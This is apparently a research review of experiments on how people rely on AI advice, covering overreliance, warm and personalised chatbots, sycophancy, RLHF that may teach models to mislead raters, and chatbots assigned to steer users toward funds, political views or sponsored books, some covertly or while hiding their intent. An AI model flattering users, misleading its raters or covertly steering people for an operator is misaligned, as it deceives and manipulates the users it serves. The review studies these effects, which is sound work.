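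When money was at stake, people requested advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the third experiment) and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on how often people declined to answer, but found no evidence that it did. The money did not come close to undoing the effect of the advice. In the third experiment, the payment rule implied an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions for people with AI and about 3 cents for people without it, while declining every question would have cost nothing.

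Advice that appeared automatically had much the same effect as advice on request. In the puzzle experiments, participants chose whether to consult the chatbot, so the results could reflect the kind of people who ask for advice. That cannot explain the result of the fourth film experiment, where everybody saw the advice. The finding also applies to products that show an AI answer above search results whether or not users want one.

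Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants cannot have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. That does not follow by Fok and Weld's standard, because participants had no way of knowing that this model was so unreliable on film details. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people decline advice as rarely when it is usually right. If they do, most of them will benefit.

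The experiments also involved hardly any conversation. Participants received static advice, a short reply they could not question. Asking "Are you sure?" might have made them either more or less doubtful of it.

### When people are free to check elsewhere

Yazan and colleagues had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared with GPT-4.1's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. Participants could write to the chatbot, press a button for a web search, or use any other site. A browser extension logged the pages they visited.

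A hurried search might confirm the wrong answers. For example, one question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but the planted error was Asian elephants, the subject of a better-known 2006 study.

Whether people checked depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants opened an ordinary website for all six questions, and 63 never opened one. About 60% never wrote to the chatbot, and a similar share never consulted another AI source, such as a second chatbot or an AI summary in a search engine. Only 13% did none of the three. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, and people who thought a question was hard for a chatbot were more likely to open a website.

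Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong made no detectable difference to whether people checked it, so hardly anyone in this experiment seems to have known when to check. Checking every answer catches some errors but takes considerable time.

The effect of checking is harder to interpret. People who consulted other AI sources more were more accurate, whereas visits to ordinary websites did not predict accuracy. This only weakly supports Yazan and colleagues' conclusion that verifying an answer with another AI tool can be a useful strategy. The same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual, so people who use several AI tools may simply be more accurate to begin with. When the researchers analysed right and wrong advice separately, visits to other AI sources predicted accuracy only when the chatbot was right, so there is no good evidence that a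 second AI helped people catch the first one's mistakes.

Ordinary websites may have done poorly partly because of the questions. The researchers picked topics on which sources conflict and took the wrong options from common misleading search results. Web search would probably do better on questions where most sources are correct.

People who knew more about how chatbots work, as measured by their familiarity with terms such as "token" and "hallucination", were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, although they did not check more often. Trust helped people when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues had found the same with a simple classifier.

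Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's style. Half of the participants saw the same answers in a warm style, with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. The warm style roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (p = .030). Someone who would otherwise agree half the time would then agree about two thirds of the time.

Warmth probably made people agree somewhat more in general, although the paper presents this as an effect on wrong answers. The estimate for right answers is almost as large and only just misses significance (p = .057). The effect across all answers was not significant either (p = .077). Warmth also had no detectable effect on accuracy or checking, and only seven participants mentioned it when asked how they had decided whom to believe. This one modest experiment is weak evidence that a chatbot's manner matters.

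The participants were probably more careful to check the chatbot's answers than most users would be. Many people dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed had a search button on every page and knew the researchers were logging their visits.

### Signs of overreliance in mouse and keyboard logs

If some people check and others do not, a designer might want to detect the second group while they are still working. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* examines whether their mouse and keyboard activity gives them away. The researchers recruited 77 people at two universities to do three tasks with GPT-4, each within 15 minutes:

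- Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with GPT-4 and once without. GPT-4 defended a wrong ranking.
- They summarised a 700-word science article. GPT-4's version contained 11 planted errors.
- They planned a trip to Copenhagen, for which the researchers had prepared 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices.

For the ranking, the overreliance score was how much further a person's answer was from the experts' ranking with GPT-4 than without it. For the other tasks, it was the share of planted errors that remained in the final text. A person who asked GPT-4 for fewer suggestions also saw fewer errors, so this second score would make them look more discerning than they were.

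The researchers cut the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used a neural network to group similar stretches. They then looked for groups that came mostly from people with high or low scores, and found five patterns.

| Behaviour | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result |
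| Reading the task first (article and trip) | pattern absent | scrolled through the task before doing anything else |
| Returning to the LLM (ranking) | went back to its reply for each item | read the reply, then ranked the items alone |
| Moving around the page (article) | scrolled in large movements and pasted long passages at the end | clicked on particular places and made small changes |
| Hesitating (ranking) | paused, typed and deleted before asking, then accepted the answer | no matching pattern |

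An assistant could use such signs during a conversation by logging actions as they happen, comparing the last minute with the known patterns, and stepping in only when they match. A person who pastes three long replies in a row without changing a word might see a request to check one price. A person who edits as they go would see nothing, so careful users would be spared constant warnings.

Even a fairly accurate detector would raise many false alarms, though. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users overrely, and the detector flags 70% of them and 20% of everyone else. It would flag 140 people who overrely and 160 who do not.

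The evidence is also far from enough to build a detector of overreliance. The researchers gave every stretch of a person's log that person's score for the whole task, so they do not know whether someone was accepting an error when they pasted. The hesitation pattern is based on only nine people, and the pattern of constantly returning to the LLM on only seven. The researchers also used their test data to choose which groups of stretches to keep, so they had no untouched data for testing how well the patterns would predict overreliance in new users.

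Most importantly, these are correlations. People may paste more because they are short of time, write slowly or don't care about the task, and any of these could also lead them to miss errors. If so, preventing them from pasting might only make them retype the same mistakes. GPT-4's replies also contained errors by design, so people who pasted them unedited were likely to score badly. With an assistant that is nearly always right, pasting replies unedited would usually be efficient, and the log alone doesn't show which situation applies.

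A designer could test whether a sign such as rapid pasting is useful by randomising the software's response to it. When the software detects rapid pasting, it would prompt a random half of the users to check a detail and leave the other half alone. Both groups would receive some right replies and some planted wrong ones. If the prompted users caught more errors without rejecting more right answers, the sign would be useful, whatever causes the rapid pasting.

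## Testing how warmth, agreement and personalisation change reliance

A friendly chatbot often also agrees with the user and remembers personal details. If people follow its advice more than a plain chatbot's, researchers can't tell from that comparison which feature made the difference. Designers need to know which one it was, because removing emojis does little harm, but removing everything the assistant knows about the user could make its advice worse.

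Four features tend to occur together:

- An assistant with a warm tone greets and praises the user and may add emojis.
- An agreeing assistant endorses the user's opinion or conduct, in whatever tone.
- An assistant with a matched style talks in a way that suits the user's personality, for example with lively replies for an outgoing person.
- An assistant with matched arguments connects its case to the user's circumstances, such as age, job or income.

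### The stock-ranking experiment

A factorial experiment varies two or more features independently, so that every combination occurs. Rahman and colleagues varied matched style and matched arguments this way. Their 240 participants, all Americans with some stock market experience, ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. They saw real market data without the companies' names, and a short case for and against each. They then talked with GPT-5.4 for up to ten minutes and ranked the companies again.

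The researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for, without regard to the participant's own ranking. The AI presented its ranking, defended its first choice, compared the companies in pairs and summed up, using only the evidence on display. For half of the participants, it adapted its tone, punctuation, hedging and reply length to their answers on a personality questionnaire. For another half, chosen independently of the first, it had to tie every reply to a fact about their life, such as their occupation or household, and it also had information about their values.

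This produced four groups of 60. The table shows how many people in each group changed their ranking. Rahman and colleagues give the figure for the plain version and the totals for each feature, and the other three cells follow from those.

| | Plain style | Matched style | Both styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| General arguments | 26.7% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Matched arguments | 55.0% | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| Both kinds of argument | 40.8% | 53.3% | 47.1% |

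Comparing the rows gives the effect of matched arguments, a rise from 35.0% to 59.2%. Comparing the columns gives the effect of matched style, a rise from 40.8% to 53.3%. Each comparison uses all 240 people, so this one experiment replaces two of the same size. A developer who had tested only the plain version against the version with both features would have found a rise of 37 percentage points, but could not have told how much of it came from each feature.

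The effect of style was statistically significant before correcting for the number of outcomes tested (p = .044), but not after. The data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to about 25 points, so they do not show that style is harmless.

A factorial design can also reveal an interaction, where one feature changes the effect of the other. Here, matched arguments added 28 points with a plain style and 20 with a matched style. This 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 24 points, so the experiment provides very little evidence on whether the two features interact. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size.

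People can change a ranking without following the AI, so Rahman and colleagues measured the distance between each participant's ranking and the AI's by adding up how many places each stock's position differed. This distance averaged 2.65 at the start, out of a possible 4. People who heard general arguments moved 0.98 closer to the AI, about 37% of the way, and people who heard matched arguments moved 1.48 closer, about 56%. Matched style made no difference to this measure (people moved 1.22 closer with it and 1.25 without it). The movement reflects the AI's influence, because the AI's ranking was unrelated to the participant's and reconsidering alone would have brought people no closer to it on average.

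However, participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, from 0 to 100. The AI's favourite gained about 27 points relative to the AI's last choice with general arguments, and about 28 with matched ones. Matched arguments may therefore have changed close decisions without making people much keener on the AI's favourite.

Matching the arguments was also more noticeable than matching the style. When people rated whether the AI had tailored its advice to them, they gave 3.4 out of 7 with general arguments and 5.6 with matched ones. Matching the style raised the corresponding rating only from 4.7 to 5.2. A more noticeable style might have had more effect.

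### What the ratings missed

After ranking the stocks again, participants rated the AI's response quality, correctness, intelligence, likeability, competence and moral character, and their willingness to use it again. None of the seven ratings differed detectably between general and matched arguments. Perceived correctness, for instance, averaged 5.38 out of 7 with general arguments and 5.42 with matched ones. For six of the seven, the researchers could rule out a difference larger than 0.4 standard deviations, a threshold they chose after collecting the data, but smaller differences remain possible.

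A company that compared these assistants only by such ratings might therefore release matched arguments without noticing that they change what users choose.

Trust also poorly predicted who followed the AI. Participants who called themselves advanced or expert investors rated the AI's moral character higher than less experienced participants did (5.46 compared with 4.75 out of 7). Yet 39% of the experienced investors changed their ranking, compared with 52% of the less experienced participants, though this difference was not significant after correction.

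The effect did show up in one self-report. On average, people rated the AI's influence on them at 4.46 out of 7 with general arguments and 5.20 with matched ones. Rahman and colleagues conclude that people can recognise influence without resisting it. That may be right, but they asked after the second ranking, when people who had switched already knew it. Warning a random half of the participants before the conversation would better test whether awareness protects them.

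The paper makes a similar claim about people who initially disagreed most with the AI. They moved further towards its ranking than others did but rated the ranking as less correct, which the paper describes as moving towards advice while doubting it. But the two findings may come from different people, since those who started far away and stayed there would also have rated the ranking as wrong. People who started further away also had more room to move, and they moved no more than anyone else as a share of the available distance.

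### Why personal details did not help in another experiment

*Personalized to Persuade* varied personal details and warmth independently and got a very different result. Its 407 British participants read about a fictional city that faced flooding. Experts had assessed the risks of a new barrier system and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected the recommended budget, then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

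The warm version praised each question and used emojis. The contextualised version said it would explain the matter in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and then drew analogies from them. With every version, 38–44% of all participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it, or 54–60% of those who had first approved it. Overall, only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approval. Neither warmth nor contextualisation detectably changed these decisions.

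The plain assistant lowered participants' confidence in the experts most. Adding only warmth or only personal details made it about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, but with both it was about as persuasive as the plain version. The researchers suggest that praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade, and that the analogies may have diluted the argument, but they did not test either explanation.

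The experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected an effect on decisions as big as the one Rahman and colleagues found. The most likely explanation for the difference is that only one of the studies used personal details that were relevant to the decision. An investor's age and income affect how much risk to take, so an argument based on them gives the investor a reason to choose differently. A fondness for cooking is irrelevant to a flood budget, so a cooking analogy adds no reason to change the decision.

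Other differences may have contributed. The AI in the stock experiment had each participant's first ranking and reasons, while the flood assistant had no information about what people had decided. The flood participants also had no previous opinion and heard a one-sided case that already persuaded more than half of those who could switch. An experimenter could find out which difference matters by keeping the task the same and varying whether the personal facts are relevant to the decision.

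The paper concludes that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. The study's design cannot support this conclusion because the assistant always spoke last, the experts never replied, and each of the assistant's answers ended by encouraging participants to reconsider the budget. A human critic who spoke last might have been just as persuasive.

The result also does not show that warmth is always harmless, since a warm style made people somewhat more likely to accept wrong answers in the fact-checking experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Rahman and colleagues cite work in which training a model to be warm made it more sycophantic and less accurate, so an experimenter who adds warmth through training may change the advice as well as the tone.

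### Agreement and conviction

Agreement has a much clearer effect on people's ratings of a model than style does. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in the UK discuss a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The researchers independently varied whether the model was extroverted or introverted and which side it took. People rated a model that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive. Matching the model's personality to theirs hardly improved ratings, and introverts were less satisfied with the introverted model than extroverts were.

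The agreeing models seemed the most persuasive but changed opinions the least. This is partly expected, since people who already agree with a model have little reason to change their opinion. Eder and colleagues also had no comparison group that skipped the conversation. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, and the researchers would have counted that change as persuasion by a disagreeing model. The size of the difference is therefore uncertain.

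An assistant that agrees with a user who is already wrong can also do harm, even though it changes nobody's mind. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this with disputes between people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first asked 11 models for personal advice and counted how often the replies endorsed the user's actions. In the version published in *Science* in March 2026, models did so 49% more often than people, according to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026). One user had hung bags of rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply told the user to take the rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

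The human replies may be a poor baseline because they came largely from Reddit, mostly as the top-voted answers, with some from professional advice columnists. Reddit users may vote for bluntness, and a friend or counsellor might be gentler, so live human advisers would be a better comparison. One set of 2,000 posts included only cases in which Reddit had judged the user to be in the wrong, so the human rate of endorsement was zero by construction. The models sided with the user in 51% of these cases, which shows how often they disagreed with Reddit's verdict but not how they compare with the people someone would normally ask.

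The preprint reports a human endorsement rate of 39% on general questions and says the models' rate was 47% higher. The models' rate was about 57% if that is a relative increase, or about 86% if it means percentage points, as the labels in the preprint's chart suggest. These rates exclude replies that took no explicit position, which were typically more than two thirds of the total, but Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted those replies in other ways. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so the rates may not hold for current assistants.

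The objection about Reddit applies less to their experiments on users, which compared one AI with another. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a written dispute and read an AI's verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how people's answers after the agreeing AI differed from those after the disagreeing one.

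| | Written dispute | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Wish to use the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

People also trusted the agreeing AI more and rated its replies as better. They called the two versions objective about equally often, so many apparently did not notice that the agreeing AI was taking their side.

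The experiment with written disputes separated agreement from tone. Half of the replies sounded like a close friend and half sounded more like a machine. The friendly voice affected how moral people thought the AI was, but it did not change their judgment of the dispute. Making a sycophantic assistant sound more formal would therefore probably not solve the main problem.

These results show that an AI's verdict matters, but they don't show how much harm comes from agreement itself. The comparison model was told to condemn the user, and no group talked to a neutral AI or used no AI at all. The disagreeing AI may have caused part of the gap in conviction by lowering it. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, and some people may have had good reason not to apologise. A third group, whose assistant asked about the other person's view without giving a verdict, would show which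 way each version had pushed people. That assistant would also be closer to what a designer might build.

### The extroverted financial adviser

Changing an adviser's personality can also change its advice. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) asked people to play an investor with particular preferences, such as steady dividends. Each person told an AI adviser what the investor wanted, discussed four stocks with it and ranked them. A financial expert had already scored how well each stock suited that investor. The analysis covered 31 people, who each consulted an extroverted adviser and a conscientious one. Both advisers were built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that is now well out of date.

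After people talked with the conscientious adviser, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.26 with the expert's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. With the extroverted adviser, the correlation was 0.12. Yet people were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again (5.5 compared with 4.9 out of 7).

The evidence that they trusted it more is weaker. They reported significantly more emotional trust, meaning they felt content to rely on it, only when both advisers had correctly understood most of the investor's preferences. Across all participants, the difference was negligible. Confidence in the advisers' knowledge of the stocks did not differ significantly either way. The paper reports no significance test for the difference in guidance, which could be due to chance with 31 people.

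If the difference is real, extroversion may not be the cause. Takayanagi and colleagues also told the extroverted adviser to be low in conscientiousness, and changed three other traits. This adviser used more positive language and tended to leave out serious drawbacks of the stocks. In the stock-ranking experiment, by contrast, matching the style did not change the evidence or the recommendation. A designer who gives an assistant a cheerful personality should check whether it still mentions the risks.

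### How training on approval can reward agreement

Users' preference for agreement matters beyond a single conversation because developers train models on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate replies, and a separate reward model learns to predict their judgments. The developer then trains the LLM to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters favour replies that agree with them, this training makes the LLM more likely to agree with users. If raters cannot spot a mistake, a well-argued wrong answer can score as highly as a right one.

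In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the agreeing AI's replies about 9% higher, which is good evidence that approval creates an incentive to agree. The experiments do not show how much of the sycophancy in existing models comes from training, because the researchers did not train any models.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the other effect, wrong answers becoming more convincing. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often people accepted the output as correct on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

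| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved of their output more often. The question-answering model had become better at inventing plausible evidence and keeping its argument consistent. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the resulting models misled people far less, which suggested that the imperfect reward had caused the misleading output.

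This evidence now looks much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They concede in the LessWrong version of their critique that their evidence is not comprehensive, so the claim may still be true of other training setups. The programming experiment was in any case a poor model of human approval, because the reward came from passing two easy tests and no person judged the programs during training.

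Feedback from annotators, who judge replies as a job, differs from feedback from users. An annotator with instructions and time to check facts has little reason to prefer flattery, but a user who has just described a quarrel has a stake in the verdict, as did the people who preferred the agreeing AI in the live chats. Training on users' ratings is therefore probably more likely to reward agreement. Developers can check this by testing the model on the same disputes and planted errors before and after such training, and comparing how often it sides with users who are wrong and how often people accept its mistakes.

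## Testing whether a chatbot can steer people towards its own goal

A bank's chatbot may give a customer bad advice about which fund to buy because the model misreads the fees, or because the bank earns more from one fund and has told the model to promote it. The customer loses the same amount either way, but the two problems need different tests. A more capable model will misread fees less often, but it may promote the bank's preferred fund more convincingly. Advice that serves the bank can also be accurate and still leave out the cheaper fund.

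Experimenters test whether a chatbot can steer people by randomly assigning its goal. The chatbot promotes option A to some participants and option B to others, while a further group gets no advice. The experimenters then measure how far choices shift towards the promoted option. To study mistakes, experimenters instead plant wrong answers and count how many people accept them.

An experiment on steering shows whether it works when a model attempts it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls this efficacy and separates it from propensity, how often a model manipulates people. A tester can estimate propensity without participants by asking the model the same question many times, changing only which option benefits the operator, and counting how often the recommendation changes with it.

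In nearly all the experiments below, the researchers gave the model its goal, so the results measure how well a model can steer people once it has one. If a model had instead acquired its goal in training, the goal would not appear in anyone's instructions, but the model's arguments should affect people in much the same way.

### A chatbot that promotes the better or the worse fund

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested steering on a choice with a right answer. Participants committed themselves to investing a fixed amount, *x*, in each of six periods. They then picked one of two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and fund B charged 6 units and 3%. The payout is proportional to (*x* − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee):

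| Amount invested | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 | 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 |
| 100 | 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 |

The index multiplies both funds equally, so the better fund stays better whatever the market does.

The adviser was GPT-5 mini, which had the amount and the fees. It had to promote one fund, chosen at random. When the researchers asked it only to find the better fund, it succeeded 99% of the time, so its bad advice in the experiment was seldom due to error. Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund.

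| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from a bank with a disclosed interest | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Assuming the advice never moved anyone away from the promoted fund, the neutral chatbot corrected about 65% of those who would have chosen badly and misled about 46% of those who would have chosen well. People could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well. Greubel and colleagues also tested a smaller group of professional financial advisers, whose influence came closer to the chatbot's but did not match it.

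Disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference. However, participants learned only that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, not which fund would trigger it, so they had reason to be suspicious but didn't know which way to adjust their choice.

They also had little reason to check, because choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested 100 units about 6 pence if the index grew at its average rate, and nobody could lose more than about 9 pence. Someone choosing a pension might well compare the fees more carefully, although real fees are also harder to compare.

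### How much conversation adds to political persuasion

Most experiments on steering concern politics, where researchers usually measure how far opinions move because there is no right answer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions from 0 to 100, and most then discussed it with one of 19 LLMs before rating it again. The most advanced models in the study were GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which newer models have since replaced.

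The researchers told each model which position to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or presenting evidence. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' final ratings.

Some participants read a 200-word message instead of talking with the chatbot. According to the version that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science*, a message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points and one by GPT-4.5 by 6.9 points. Conversations with the same models moved it 2.9 and 3.6 points further, or roughly 50% more. (The paper reports the first increase as 41%, but 2.9 is 48% of 6.1.)

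The study's main purpose was to find out what makes a model more persuasive. Much of a model's persuasiveness came from post-training, which shapes how a model replies and takes place after it has learned from large amounts of text. The table shows how each change affected persuasion and, where the paper reports it, the share of the model's factual claims that were accurate.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
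|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| A reward model picks the most persuasive of 12 or more draft replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | +2.3 | −16 (newer GPT-4o, compared with other instructions) |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | +1.6 | – |
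| Personalisation | +0.4 | – |
| Training on earlier successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |

Personalisation did little here, although arguments matched to an investor's circumstances changed stock rankings considerably in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues.

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also led them to make more factual claims. When the newer GPT-4o had to use evidence, it made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

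Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16%. False claims do not seem to explain the persuasion, because a model that the researchers told to make up facts was less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making many claims.

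### Why smaller studies found no advantage for conversation

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared reading a single GPT-4 message with having a six-turn conversation with the model, using 3,681 Americans and the topics of immigration and politics in the classroom. Most versions moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points, and arguing with the model was no more persuasive than reading one general message. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), a study of 200 people in Hebrew, found that participants changed 19.2% of their answers after chatting with a GPT-4 bot and 18.4% after reading paragraphs it wrote.

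The Hebrew study conflicts less with the large one than it appears to. It had only 50 people per group, so it could easily have missed even a five-point difference. The bot also took a random side on each question, so it often agreed with the participant from the start and had nothing to change.

The American study is harder to dismiss, because Argyle and colleagues could detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points and so would have detected a 3-point gain like the one in Britain. But all the effects in their experiment were smaller than in the British one. If conversation increases an effect of 2.5 to 4 points by half, the gain is only about 1.3 to 2 points, which is near the limit of what they could detect.

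Their conversations also contained much the same arguments as their messages. They checked this by having GPT-4o summarize each text in one sentence and comparing the summaries. In the British study, a nine-minute conversation could include many facts that did not fit into 200 words. The most likely explanation for the conflict is therefore that conversation persuades people mainly by giving them more material, and that the back-and-forth itself adds little. Neither study tested this directly, because neither had a group that read other people's transcripts.

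*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between single messages and conversations either, but its evidence is inconclusive. It had eight results for single messages and four for conversations, from different experiments, and it measured how persuasive LLMs were relative to humans.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared current models with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. British participants discussed policies by text with a person or with a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win £1,000.

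| Persuader | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but the coaching did not make them significantly more persuasive than before.

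The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and delays, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7. The AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. This fits the earlier finding about information. However, the restriction changed speed and length together, so the result does not show which mattered more.

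The result also depends on the medium. Canvassers usually talk to people in person, and debaters speak far faster than 54 words in 95 seconds. The experiment shows that AI outperforms experts in typed conversations between strangers, which is also where chatbots operate. The effects faded from 12.9 points immediately after talking with the AI to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

Campaigns seldom get fourteen minutes of a voter's attention, so advertisements are a more realistic comparison than debaters. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive. But advertisements reach people who did not ask for them. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion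 Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. Experiments that pay people to discuss a topic test only whether they accept the message.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both steps. They built a chatbot service with web search and voice, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in three American states. After a month of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered one of three groups for eight weeks:

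- The covert group's chatbot argued against their opinion on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- The control group used the ordinary chatbot.
- The overt group also used the ordinary chatbot, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

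The researchers chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and it relates to everyday subjects such as work and money. They expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see it mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added economic news and suggested topics for all three groups, yet 40% of the covert group had still never seen it mentioned by the end.

Covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. By this measure, eight weeks of covert argument changed about 1 vote in 100 (interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation changed 21. These vote figures are shares of people, so they are not comparable with the points on a 0–100 scale in the British experiments.

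Low exposure explains only part of the difference. Dividing the covert effect by the 51-point increase in exposure gives an effect of 0.068 for those who encountered the arguments, still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Timing probably exaggerated the gap too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, while many people in the covert group had last encountered an argument days or weeks before the survey. Among people whose chats had offered an opening within a day of the survey, the estimated effect on those exposed was 0.14. They were not a random group, but the figure suggests some of the covert effect had worn off by the time of the survey.

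A smaller test in the same study is more relevant to advice. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a balanced view and others a favourable one without telling them. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Covert influence was considerably stronger when people were already discussing the subject.

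The main result offers only limited reassurance, because a chatbot with a political agenda has to wait for a relevant topic to come up. In the covert group, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. A bank's chatbot could steer people towards the bank's own funds more easily, because customers start the conversation by asking which fund to buy.

### Sponsored books and what disclosure did

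When people shop, they raise the subject themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it got five books, one of which the researchers had randomly made "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Participants who used a chatbot got one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and results did not differ significantly between models.

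| Condition | How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | at the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement | shown first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | the model tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, disclosed persuasion | the same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
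| Chat, concealed persuasion | the model also had to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person said were being promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. In the ordinary persuasion condition, only 22% of people noticed any bias.

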